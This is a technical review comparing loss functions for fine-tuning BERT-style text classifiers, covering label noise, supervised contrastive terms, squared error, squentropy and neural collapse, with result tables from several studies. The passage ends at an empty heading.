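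Half of the Hausa training labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35 points. The best remedy raised it by less than 1.5 points. The losses separated right from wrong labels less well than under random noise, so BERT learned both at similar speeds. A loss that gives less weight to labels the model assigns low probability would probably not help much either, since the model soon assigns these wrong labels high probability.

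In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) found over five runs that wrong labels reduced accuracy from 82.7% to 47.0% on Hausa, where 50% of the labels were wrong, and from 76.2% to 64.7% on Yorùbá, where a third were. Removing the training examples with the highest loss reduced the share of wrong Hausa labels only to 47%. Their best method, which trains two classifiers and learns only from examples on which they agree, gained 2 to 3 points on both datasets but did worse than plain BERT on two English datasets with imitated human errors.

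Some of the labels counted as errors may not be wrong. On SNLI, replacing 30% of the labels with crowd workers' labels lowered accuracy only from 85.0% to 82.0%. In one pair, the first sentence describes children in a classroom watching a woman at the front, and the second says that she is teaching them. The two labels differ on whether the first sentence implies the second, and a reader could defend either.

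*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares real and simulated label errors on the same 5,885 news sentences. It includes six sets of named-entity labels with real errors and a simulated version of each, in which one class is changed to another about as often as in the real set, but in randomly chosen words. The table gives the F1 score of a large multilingual RoBERTa on clean test data, averaged over three runs. The model scored 94.0 when trained on clean labels.

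| Source of the labels | Share wrong | Real errors | Simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, best available answer | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching against a knowledge base | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Hand-written rules and other weak sources | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

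Real errors hurt performance more than simulated ones in five of the six cases, even though the simulated sets had slightly more wrong labels. At an error rate of about 5%, real errors made by experts lowered the model's score by 4 points, while simulated errors had almost no effect.

When Merdjanovska and colleagues trained for 100 passes, the flat phase that Tänzer and colleagues had described appeared only with simulated errors. The model fitted the real errors from the start and never matched the clean labels better than the faulty ones. Stopping at the best moment, which they chose using the test set, therefore raised the average score only from 77.2 to 77.8 (these averages include the clean set). Training only on the error-free sentences raised it to 86.0, but this required knowing which ones they were. The best practical method reached 78.4.

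### Larger models and LoRA

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* randomly flipped sentiment labels for three decoder models, which produced the label as text. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

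All three lost accuracy steeply as the share of flipped labels approached 50%, the limit for two classes. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, probably by chance, since its results at 40% depended heavily on the random seed. Typing and grammar errors in the same share of training texts changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so wrong labels are a far bigger problem than errors in the text.

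LoRA may offer some protection against wrong labels because its small added matrices cannot store many exceptions. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that when LoRA changes a d-by-k weight matrix using added matrices of rank r (their inner size), it cannot fit every possible labelling of n examples once n exceeds r(d + k − r). For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 4, the limit is 6,128 examples. A few-shot training set is far smaller, so the theorem does not rule out LoRA fitting all of its wrong labels.

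Steele trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on AG News with 30% random label noise. Plain cross-entropy scored 91.5% and label smoothing 91.7%. Training two networks on each other's low-loss examples also scored 91.5%, as did Steele's own method, which flags examples that a rank-16 adapter fits and a rank-4 adapter does not. Steele's method found the wrong labels with an F1 score of 91%, so its main use is in cleaning data. Several of the text results come from a single run, and Steele does not compare the methods with full fine-tuning.

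*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) also uses two sets of LoRA matrices. It lets one change quickly at first and the other only later, so the first should learn the right labels and the second the wrong ones. The method keeps a label if the first set fits it better than the second does. On a question-sorting task with 40% random label noise, 99% of the labels it kept were right, compared with 60% for keeping the examples with the lowest loss and 70% for asking GPT-4o. However, the detector's training relies on labels from GPT-4o. In Steele's test on AG News, the method scored 90.3%, below plain cross-entropy, though Steele did little tuning.

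### One wrong label among twenty

Random labelling errors do little harm in large datasets because many similar texts with correct labels offset them. In a set of 20 examples, there may be no similar text. If the only review of a documentary has the wrong label, the set contains no correctly labelled documentary review to offset it, and the random error acts like a systematic one for every new documentary review.

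Even if the other 19 texts do show the right pattern, under cross-entropy the wrong label can come to pull as hard as all of them combined. At first each of the 20 texts has a pull of about 0.5, so the wrong one supplies a twentieth of the total. Once the model gives each of the 19 correct labels a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, the correct labels pull with 0.05 each, or 0.95 together, and the wrong label also pulls with 0.95. With q = 0.7 the wrong label would have about an eighth of the others' combined pull, and with absolute error a nineteenth. A tolerant loss could therefore make a real difference if the model finds the right pattern in the first place, but a network of this size can still fit all 20 labels if training goes on long enough.

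Wrong labels also add to the variation between training sets. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, about 12% of training sets of 20 texts contain no wrong labels and about 13% contain four or more.

These calculations still need to be tested by experiment. The smallest training set in the BERT studies above, the Yorùbá headlines, had 1,340 examples, and neither study that used it tried a noise-tolerant loss. Gunel and colleagues did not test wrong labels. Their noise test alters the input texts by translating them into another language and back, but does not change the labels.

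## Adding a supervised contrastive term

Gunel and colleagues based their case against cross-entropy on one comparison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with cross-entropy alone, then with a supervised contrastive loss added, and accuracy rose by more than ten points on one task. How well this supports their case depends largely on what caused the gain.

### The combined loss

A supervised contrastive loss compares each text in a batch (the anchor) with the other texts in the batch. It is low when the anchor's features are more similar to those of its own class than to those of other classes. For anchor i it is

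s_i = −1/(N_i − 1) · Σ_j log [ exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(u_i · u_k / τ) ]

Here j runs over the other texts of the anchor's class, and N_i is the number of texts of that class in the batch. The vector u_i holds the encoder's features scaled to length 1, so every similarity u_i · u_j lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar texts from dissimilar ones. The full loss is

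(1 − λ) · cross-entropy + λ · Σ_i s_i

Gunel and colleagues tried six values of λ and four of τ. The best models nearly always had λ = 0.9 and τ = 0.3.

Suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.9 with the one other text of its class, and 0.5 and 0.1 with two texts of another class. Dividing by the temperature of 0.3 and taking exponentials gives 20.1, 5.3 and 1.4. The same-class text has 20.1 / 26.8 = 0.75 of the total, so the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. If the similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 were swapped, the loss would be 2.95. The low temperature makes training concentrate on the texts that are hardest to tell apart. With the original similarities, the other-class text at 0.5 is pushed away from the anchor nearly four times as strongly as the one at 0.1. With a temperature of 1, the ratio would be only 1.5.

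The contrastive loss uses the same softmax formula, with other texts in place of the rows of the head. Its gradient therefore reaches the encoder without passing through the head's random weights, whereas the first cross-entropy gradients must pass through them. Cross-entropy still has to train the head, but its weight of 0.1 probably does little to slow this down, because the size of Adam's steps barely depends on the size of the gradient. The contrastive loss may outweigh cross-entropy by more than nine to one, since the printed formula sums the contrastive losses in a batch but averages the cross-entropy losses.

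### Results with RoBERTa-large

For each training-set size, Gunel and colleagues drew ten random training sets and fine-tuned a model on each, with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001. They tested on half of the original GLUE validation set and took their validation examples from the same set.

They also ran a control that replaced the contrastive term with a second cross-entropy term but kept the normalised features and the temperature. The table gives test accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

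| Labels | Task | Cross-entropy | With contrastive term | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | SST-2 | 85.9 (2.1) | 88.1 (3.3) | 86.5 (2.2) |
| 20 | QNLI | 65.0 (2.0) | 75.7 (4.8) | 75.1 (3.5) |
| 20 | MNLI | 39.3 (2.5) | 42.7 (4.6) | 40.8 (3.7) |
| 100 | SST-2 | 91.1 (1.3) | 92.8 (1.3) | 91.7 (0.5) |
| 100 | QNLI | 81.9 (0.4) | 82.5 (0.4) | 81.7 (0.5) |
| 100 | MNLI | 59.2 (2.1) | 61.1 (3.0) | 56.0 (4.0) |
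| 1,000 | SST-2 | 94.0 (0.6) | 94.1 (0.5) | 94.0 (0.7) |
| 1,000 | QNLI | 89.2 (0.6) | 89.8 (0.4) | 89.3 (1.0) |
| 1,000 | MNLI | 81.4 (0.2) | 81.5 (0.2) | 81.2 (0.2) |

With 20 labelled examples, the contrastive term added 10.7 points on QNLI, 3.4 on MNLI and 2.2 on SST-2. Accuracy on MNLI was still 42.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. With 1,000 labelled examples, the gains shrank to between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

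On QNLI, the control gained 10.1 of the 10.7 points without contrasting texts, so nearly all of the largest gain came from rescaling the features. The control gained only 1.5 of the 3.4 points on MNLI and 0.6 of the 2.2 on SST-2. With 100 labels, it did worse than plain cross-entropy on MNLI. The contrastive term beat the control in all nine rows, so contrast itself probably helps a little. With 20 labels, its lead over the control was 0.6 to 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation of either method.

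The results on the full datasets were similar. Averaged over six GLUE tasks, plain cross-entropy scored 88.8, the contrastive version 90.0 and the control 89.9.

Batch size may also matter, because a larger batch gives each anchor more texts to compare with, although a training set of 20 texts cannot fill a batch of 256. On the full datasets with the smaller RoBERTa, adding the contrastive term improved on the control by 0.1 to 0.9 points with batches of 16 and 0.9 to 2.0 points with batches of 256.

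### The best three runs of ten

Every few-shot score in the table is the average of the three runs, out of ten, with the highest validation accuracy. Gunel and colleagues did this to reduce the variation between training sets, but it also favours the method whose scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve and the validation set ranks the runs correctly, the best three of ten average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. Two methods that both average 70, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 points, would then score 73.2 and 76.4.

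With 20 labels, the spread was larger with the contrastive term on all three tasks, so the selection probably raised the contrastive runs' scores more than the baseline's. The larger spread also goes against the paper's hypothesis that a similarity-based loss would make fine-tuning more stable. With 100 or 1,000 labels, the spreads were mostly about equal.

The selection also makes the baseline look better than it would in practice. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with the same loss on 32 labelled SST-2 examples and averaged 81.4 over all five runs, whereas the baseline here scored 85.9 with only 20.

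Gunel and colleagues report extremely small p-values, such as 10⁻⁴⁶ for QNLI with 20 labels, but do not name the test they used. Three runs per method are too few to justify such values. Applying Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, to the published means and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.05 for QNLI, 0.3 for MNLI and 0.4 for SST-2. The reported values may come from treating every test example as a separate trial, which would ignore the variation between runs.

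The experiment used the same 500 or so validation labels to choose when to stop training, which three runs to report and which of the 24 combinations of λ and τ to use. Plain cross-entropy has neither λ nor τ, so the new loss had more chances to fit the validation set.

Someone who actually had 520 labels would do better to train on more of them. In the same table, moving from 20 to 100 training labels with plain cross-entropy adds 16.9 points on QNLI, 19.9 on MNLI and 5.2 on SST-2, more than the contrastive term added on each task.

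### Transfer and noisy text

Gunel and colleagues also tested another kind of robustness by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on all of SST-2, then again on 40 labelled reviews from each of two other sentiment datasets. On Amazon-2, cross-entropy scored 87.4 with a standard deviation of 6.4, and the combined loss scored 90.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6. On Yelp-2, cross-entropy scored 90.8 (2.2) and the combined loss scored 91.2 (0.4).

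This is the paper's best evidence that the new loss makes training more stable. But these figures also come from the best three runs of ten, and a single weak run could produce the whole gap. For example, runs of 91.1, 91.1 and 80.0 average 87.4, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The experiment also used the combined loss in both rounds of training, so it cannot show which round mattered.

The second experiment added three noisy copies of each of the 100 labelled examples, made by translating the text into German and back at several levels of randomness. Averaged over those levels, accuracy was higher with the contrastive term by 0.4 points on SST-2, 2.5 on QNLI and 7.0 on MNLI. On MNLI, the extra texts lowered accuracy from 59.2% to an average of 52.7% with cross-entropy alone, but only from 61.1% to 59.7% with the contrastive term.

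At the highest level of randomness, the translations changed the meaning of some texts. In one MNLI sentence, an apartment complex became a "medical property" and a chemical spill became a "blood positive substance". Such changes can easily alter whether one sentence implies another, so some of the new examples probably had wrong labels. The gain on MNLI may therefore reflect some tolerance of wrong labels as well as of garbled text. Gunel and colleagues did not report the normalisation control for either experiment.

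### Contrast on top of prompts

The contrastive term might help only because it compensates for a poor random initialisation of the classification head. Adding it to prompt-based fine-tuning, which has no new head, can test this. Jian, Gao and Vosoughi did so in *Contrastive Learning for Prompt-Based Few-Shot Language Learners* (2022), using the smaller RoBERTa and 16 examples per class. They made a second version of each text with a different prompt template and different worked examples, then pulled together the representations of all versions of texts from the same class.

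Across 15 tasks, the contrastive term raised scores by an average of 2.5 points over Gao and colleagues' prompting method. The largest gain was 6.3 points, on a task about matching questions. QNLI rose from 60.7 to 66.4, MNLI from 61.0 to 64.0 and SST-2 from 89.2 to 90.6. Because prompting does not add a new classification head, the head cannot explain all of the benefit of contrast. The effect on stability was mixed. The spread between five random splits of the data fell on seven tasks, rose on six and stayed the same on two.

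One weakness of the comparison is that the new method makes twice as many weight updates as the baseline, because each step of the published procedure updates once for cross-entropy and again for the contrastive loss. Longer training alone helps BERT when labels are few, though this baseline already trained for 1,000 steps. Jian and colleagues also tested a contrastive loss that ignores the labels and pulls together only versions of the same text. It scored below the prompting baseline on 13 of the 15 tasks, so extra updates do not help unless they come from a suitable loss.

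With RoBERTa-large, the gain was similar, averaging 2.4 points when both methods used the same settings. Gao and colleagues got their published scores with a tuned batch size and learning rate and better-chosen worked examples. Against those scores, the lead averaged 1.4 points over 14 tasks.

### Attempts to repeat the gain

Moukafih, Ghogho and Smaili (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, retested the combined loss while developing a variant. They used the smaller RoBERTa and averaged all ten runs. Their variant splits the contrastive loss into two parts, one that pulls texts of the same class together and one that pushes different classes apart, and gives each its own weight.

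| Labels | Task | Cross-entropy | Combined loss of Gunel and colleagues | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | SST-2 | 59.7 (5.9) | 60.3 (5.3) | 72.1 (5.4) |
| 20 | QNLI | 50.6 (1.8) | 50.8 (1.8) | 51.9 (1.6) |
| 20 | MNLI | 34.1 (1.5) | 33.3 (1.5) | 34.8 (1.1) |
| 50 | SST-2 | 81.6 (1.6) | 81.4 (4.8) | 81.9 (1.6) |
| 50 | QNLI | 61.2 (2.5) | 66.0 (2.4) | 62.1 (4.2) |
| 50 | MNLI | 37.4 (2.1) | 38.2 (1.1) | 39.6 (1.8) |
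| 100 | SST-2 | 85.3 (1.4) | 85.4 (1.3) | 85.6 (1.4) |
| 100 | QNLI | 72.7 (1.4) | 73.4 (1.1) | 73.4 (1.2) |
| 100 | MNLI | 44.9 (1.5) | 43.8 (1.9) | 46.5 (1.7) |

The combined loss gained 4.8 points on QNLI with 50 labels, but its average gain across the other eight rows was almost zero. This is not a strict replication, because the model is smaller. With 20 labels, the model learned almost nothing on QNLI and MNLI under any loss, so no loss could do much better than another.

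Weighting the two parts of the contrastive term separately improved results by 12 points on SST-2 with 20 labels, but by only about 1 point on QNLI and MNLI. The best setting put nine times as much weight on pushing classes apart as on pulling texts of the same class together, and left 70% of the total weight on cross-entropy. The variant also draws a separate mini-batch from each class, which keeps the classes balanced at every update. That balance could help by itself when there are only 20 texts.

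Li and Zhu (2026), in *ACL*, ran a more recent test on the full GLUE datasets. When they fine-tuned the smaller BERT on RTE with five seeds, cross-entropy averaged 65.3 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the combined loss averaged 65.8 with a standard deviation of 0.84. The contrastive term thus raised the mean by half a point but more than doubled the standard deviation. Across seven GLUE tasks, it raised BERT's score on three and lowered it on four. With the smaller RoBERTa, it raised five scores and lowered two, and no gain was larger than 0.6 points.

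These results also suggest that the original baseline was weak on QNLI. Using the full dataset and the smaller RoBERTa, Gunel and colleagues raised accuracy from 88.2% to 92.5% by adding the contrastive term. Li and Zhu reached 91.8% with the same encoder and plain cross-entropy, training for 15 passes with a warm-up, and adding the contrastive term raised that only to 92.1%. The two setups differ in other ways, including head design, but better-tuned cross-entropy seems able to achieve most of the gain.

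The best weight for the contrastive term, λ, also differs between studies. Li and Zhu found that values around 0.01 or 0.02 worked best, compared with 0.9 in the original study. Part of this difference may come from whether the code sums or averages the contrastive losses in a batch.

Li and Zhu argue that the two losses conflict. After fine-tuning, the angle between their gradients ranged from 75 to 105 degrees. But in a space with about 110 million dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so these angles fit largely unrelated losses at least as well as conflicting ones. To address the conflict, they treated the rows of the head as extra texts in the contrastive loss, and dropped that loss on any batch where the angle exceeded 90 degrees. This improved on plain cross-entropy by at most 1.7 points on any task.

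Audibert, Gauffre and Amini (2024) compared the two losses as alternatives in *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning*. They trained an encoder with the supervised contrastive loss alone, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of about 18,000 posts on 20 topics, this scored 86.68%, compared with 86.60% for cross-entropy.

Most of that study concerns texts and images that can have several labels at once. One of its contrastive losses compares each example only with a learned vector for each label, not with other examples, which makes it very similar to cross-entropy with normalised features. It did about as well as the losses that compare examples with each other. Audibert and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses help partly because they are easy to train. This fits the QNLI result, where normalised features and a temperature were enough. On a set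 of tweets with only 11 possible labels, most of the contrastive losses did worse than the standard ones.

Work on images has kept the original recipe but changed the contrastive term. In *CLCE*, Long, Zhuang and colleagues also settled on a weight of 0.9, and emphasised the examples from other classes that look most like the anchor. With one labelled image per class, their loss beat cross-entropy by 2.7 points on average using a modern pre-trained model. They report that earlier supervised contrastive losses did worse than cross-entropy with batches of 64 or 128 images. If the same is true of text, the original loss is poorly suited to batches of 16.

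### Training on pairs first

*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit, a popular few-shot method that drops cross-entropy from encoder training entirely. SetFit makes 20 same-class and 20 mixed-class pairs of training texts for each class, and trains the encoder to give similar features to texts in same-class pairs and dissimilar features to texts in mixed-class pairs. It then fits a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, on the finished features. Twenty texts give 190 different pairs, so there is more to train on, although the pairs contain no information beyond the 20 labels.

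With 8 examples per class, SetFit averaged 62.3 over five datasets, while fine-tuning RoBERTa-large averaged 43.0. With 64 per class, the scores were 75.3 and 69.7, and the average spread across ten training sets was 1.3 points for SetFit and 7.8 for fine-tuning. SetFit's gains are much larger than any from adding a contrastive term, but the loss is only one difference between SetFit and fine-tuning. SetFit starts from an encoder already trained to give similar sentences similar features. It also trains the classification head after the encoder, so the encoder never receives gradients through a head with random weights.

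Two studies from 2026 help separate these effects by keeping the encoder the same. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, SetFit beat a classical statistical classifier on the same encoder's frozen features in 11 of 16 settings. It also beat LoRA with a new softmax head at every training-set size on two customer-request datasets with 77 and 150 classes. The paper suggests that learning so many new rows of the softmax head from scratch is harder than learning which texts belong together.

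*Signals and Queries* (2026) found no such benefit. It trained one classifier per policy on 20 example texts, and SetFit did slightly worse than logistic regression on the same encoder, not fine-tuned. It attributes the limit mainly to which cases the 20 examples happened to cover, rather than to the classifier or the encoder. If that is right, changing the loss would not have helped much.

Researchers have also begun to use contrastive terms with larger models. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025) first fine-tunes models on English data with cross-entropy, then adds contrastive terms while adapting them to another language with a few examples. Its models include the decoders Gemma 2 and Mistral, which it adapts with LoRA. The control that accounted for most of the gain on QNLI would take little compute on such models too, since it needs only normalised features, a temperature and a second cross-entropy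 term.

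## Replacing cross-entropy with squared error

The contrastive experiments add a second loss but keep cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy while keeping the same model and data tests more directly whether it is at fault. Hui and Belkin did this on a large scale with squared error, the usual loss for predicting numbers.

### A loss with a finite target

Squared error compares the logits with the label directly, without a softmax. With C classes, the loss of one example is

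ℓ = (1/C) · [ (z_y − 1)² + Σ_{k≠y} z_k² ]

The loss is zero when the labelled class has a logit of 1 and every other class has a logit of 0. The gradient on each logit is 2/C times the difference between the logit and its target. The table compares the two losses for two classes.

| Logits (correct class first) | Cross-entropy | Its gradient on the correct logit | Squared error | Its gradient on the correct logit |
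|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0) | 10.000 | −1.000 | 60.5 | −11 |
| (0, 0) | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | −0.119 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 40.5 | 9 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit rises, whereas squared error increases once that logit passes 1, so larger weights no longer reduce the loss after the model fits the training examples. But squared error has no upper limit on its gradient for badly wrong predictions, so it lacks the protection against wrong labels that the noise-tolerant losses were designed to provide.

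Squared error's finite target does not necessarily lead to a poor margin. Hui and Belkin cite a 2021 proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that squared error and the hinge loss give the same classifier in some settings with many more weights than examples.

Leaving out the softmax is important because, with it, the two-class gradient on the correct logit would have size 2p(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. At p = 0.01 that is 0.02, about a fiftieth of cross-entropy's 0.99, so the model would hardly learn from its worst mistakes. Hui and Belkin found that the softmax seemed to impede training. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, a theoretical analysis of a linear classifier with many classes, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that squared error after a softmax learns more slowly than cross-entropy throughout training.

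When there are many classes, the factor 1/C also makes the gradient on the correct logit tiny. For tasks with 42 or more classes, Hui and Belkin therefore raised the target from 1 to M and multiplied the correct class's term by k. With 1,000 classes they used k = 15 and M = 30, which makes the first gradient on the correct logit 450 times larger. Their BERT tasks had at most 20 classes and needed no rescaling.

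### The 28 tasks

Each task paired a network with a dataset from text, speech recognition or image classification. Hui and Belkin trained each network five times with each loss, starting from different random weights. They reused training settings that researchers had chosen for cross-entropy in earlier papers, and adjusted only the learning rate and, where needed, the rescaling.

Squared error did at least as well as cross-entropy on 22 of the 28 tasks, including 12 of the 14 text tasks and 7 of the 8 speech tasks. Cross-entropy did slightly better on images, mostly because of one network, EfficientNet, which scored 77.0% on ImageNet with cross-entropy and 74.6% with squared error.

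Six of the tasks used the smaller BERT, fine-tuned in the usual way. QQP involves matching questions, text-c5 assigns paper titles to one of five conferences, and text-c20 assigns programming questions to one of 20 tags. The table gives average test accuracy, with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets.

| Task | Training examples | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
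| MRPC | 3,700 | 82.1 (0.766) | 83.8 (0.484) |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 93.9 (0.173) | 94.0 (0.279) |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 90.6 (0.205) | 90.6 (0.241) |
| QQP | 364,000 | 88.9 (0.063) | 88.9 (0.045) |
| text-c5 | 2,100 | 80.5 (0.167) | 80.6 (0.147) |
| text-c20 | 28,000 | 85.2 (0.080) | 85.6 (0.172) |

Squared error gives a clear gain only on MRPC, of 1.7 points. MRPC is also the only one of the six on which squared error had a higher learning rate (0.00005 instead of 0.00002) and more passes through the data (five instead of three). Squared error still scored 83.6 with three passes, so the extra passes matter little, but the learning rate may matter more. On the validation set the gap was only 0.3 points.

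Two older LSTM-based networks also did better on MRPC with squared error, by 0.8 and 3.8 points, again with twice the learning rate used for cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin suggest that the advantage may depend on dataset size, since MRPC is small. But text-c5 is smaller and showed almost no gain, and in speech recognition the advantage was largest on the biggest dataset.

Hui and Belkin conclude that squared error is less sensitive than cross-entropy to random initialisation, with a smaller standard deviation on 21 of the 28 tasks. By my count, the standard deviations they list are smaller for squared error in 19 of 29 rows, with one tie. For BERT, squared error had a smaller standard deviation on three tasks and a larger one on three. Standard deviations from five runs are very rough. One has to be about three times another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the six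 BERT pairs differs by that much.

These experiments also cannot show whether squared error prevents failed runs, because no runs failed. A single failure on MRPC, at about 68% accuracy, would have pushed the standard deviation of five runs above 6 points. The smallest training set had 2,100 examples, twice the upper limit of few-shot training.

### Squentropy

Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, combined the two losses. Squentropy keeps cross-entropy and adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes:

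ℓ = −log p_y + (1/(C − 1)) · Σ_{k≠y} z_k²

Cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between logits, so with two classes the logits (2, 0) and (1, −1), correct class first, both have a loss of 0.127. Under squentropy the second pair has a loss of 1.127, because the wrong logit is not at zero. This penalty keeps the wrong logits near zero, though the correct logit can still grow without limit. In three image networks, the last layer's weights stayed much smaller with squentropy than with cross-entropy.

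Squentropy has no settings to tune, and the BERT models trained with it used the learning rate and number of passes chosen for cross-entropy. This makes it a cleaner test than squared error. The table gives the results for BERT. The last three columns show the calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Task | Cross-entropy accuracy | Squentropy accuracy | Calibration error, cross-entropy | Squared error | Squentropy |
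|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 82.1 | 84.0 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| SST-2 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 6.7 | 19.8 | 7.0 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 91.0 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| QQP | 88.9 | 89.0 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| text-c5 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 14.9 | 46.7 | 12.4 |
| text-c20 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 16.2 | 69.2 | 10.5 |

(The scores on text-c5 and text-c20 are about 4 points away from those in the earlier paper, as if the two rows had changed places.)

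The gain on MRPC is 1.9 points, this time with the same learning rate for both losses. This is about five times its standard error, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. The other gains are between 0.1 and 0.7 points. The standard deviation on MRPC fell from 0.766 to 0.285. Squentropy had a smaller standard deviation than cross-entropy on five of the six BERT tasks, though most of the differences were tiny.

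Squentropy had the best or equal best accuracy on 24 of the 34 tasks, and it was the best calibrated on 26 of the 32 where Hui and colleagues could measure calibration. They also trained a small network from scratch on 121 tabular datasets, most with under 5,000 rows, and squentropy beat cross-entropy on 94. It seemed to help more when they cut a dataset down. Its lead over cross-entropy was 0.8 points on all of CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on a subset. Plain squared error did worse than cross-entropy on both subsets they tried.

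Squared error's very poor calibration on text-c20 comes mostly from how calibration is measured. With C classes, a softmax over the target logits (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) gives the correct class a probability of e / (e + C − 1), which is 0.73 with two classes but only 0.13 with 20. A model that is right 81% of the time then looks about 68 points underconfident. The raw scores are a better guide because each one estimates the probability of its class. For a review that 70% of readers call positive, the expected squared error is lowest when the score for "positive" is 0.7.

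### Tighter classes, less reusable features

The choice of loss can also affect how well a network's features transfer to other tasks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an image network on ImageNet with nine losses, eight times each. They tuned each loss separately, then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of eight other image datasets.

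The table shows five of the nine. Class separation runs from 0 to 1 and is high when images of one class have nearly identical features. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax computes the logits from normalised features and normalised head rows.

| Loss in pre-training | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models, frozen features | Eight datasets, full fine-tuning |
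|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Every alternative loss except squared error beat cross-entropy on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin, yet cross-entropy gave the best frozen features for most of the other datasets. Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to class separation. A network that maps every car to nearly the same point classifies "car" well but loses the information that distinguishes one model of car from another.

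Changing the temperature of a single loss, cosine softmax, produced the same trade-off. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but lowered the score on car models from 62.9% to 38.6%.

Kornblith and colleagues varied the pre-training loss, so their result does not bear directly on the choice of a fine-tuning loss. It does suggest that an encoder fine-tuned with squared error would be a worse starting point for a second, different task. Someone who needs only one classifier would lose nothing, and might even gain. When they trained a new head for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 images, the features with the greatest separation did much better than those from cross-entropy. Full fine-tuning nearly erased the differences, because the loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which change a lot during fine-tuning.

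### Many losses, one final geometry

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, argue that the choice of loss stops mattering if the network is large enough and trains for long enough. Their argument rests on a pattern called neural collapse, which appears late in training:

- All training examples of a class end up with the same features, at a single point.
- These points lie as far apart as possible and at equal distances from each other. Two classes sit on opposite sides of the overall average, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
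- The head's row for each class points in the same direction as that class's features, so the classifier simply picks the nearest class point.

According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the arrangement is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of features, which holds for two classes and 1,024 features.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this arrangement gives the lowest possible loss for cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p to give easy examples less weight. Earlier work had shown the same for squared error. The proof uses the fact that, for a given total gap between the correct logit and the others, each of the three losses is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal. Combined with weight decay, which keeps the features and the head small, this symmetry leads to evenly spaced classes. The arrangements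 that the losses produce then differ only in scale and rotation.

In their experiments, image networks trained with the four losses reached almost the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the networks were wide and trained for 800 passes. Accuracy differed noticeably between losses when the networks were narrower or the training was shorter.

Ordinary fine-tuning is closer to the short runs, because three passes through a few hundred texts leave the model far from any final geometry. The theorem therefore does not rule out an advantage for one loss in this setting. The theorem also assumes balanced classes and treats the features as numbers that training can set freely, which ignores the pre-trained encoder and the randomly initialised head.

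With few labels, even complete collapse would do little to determine how a model classifies new texts, because it describes only the training examples. Two runs can map the same 20 training texts to the same two points and still classify a new text differently. Zhou and colleagues note that identical training features do not guarantee identical results on new data, and cite a 2022 study in which test features did not collapse.

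### Comparisons with few labels

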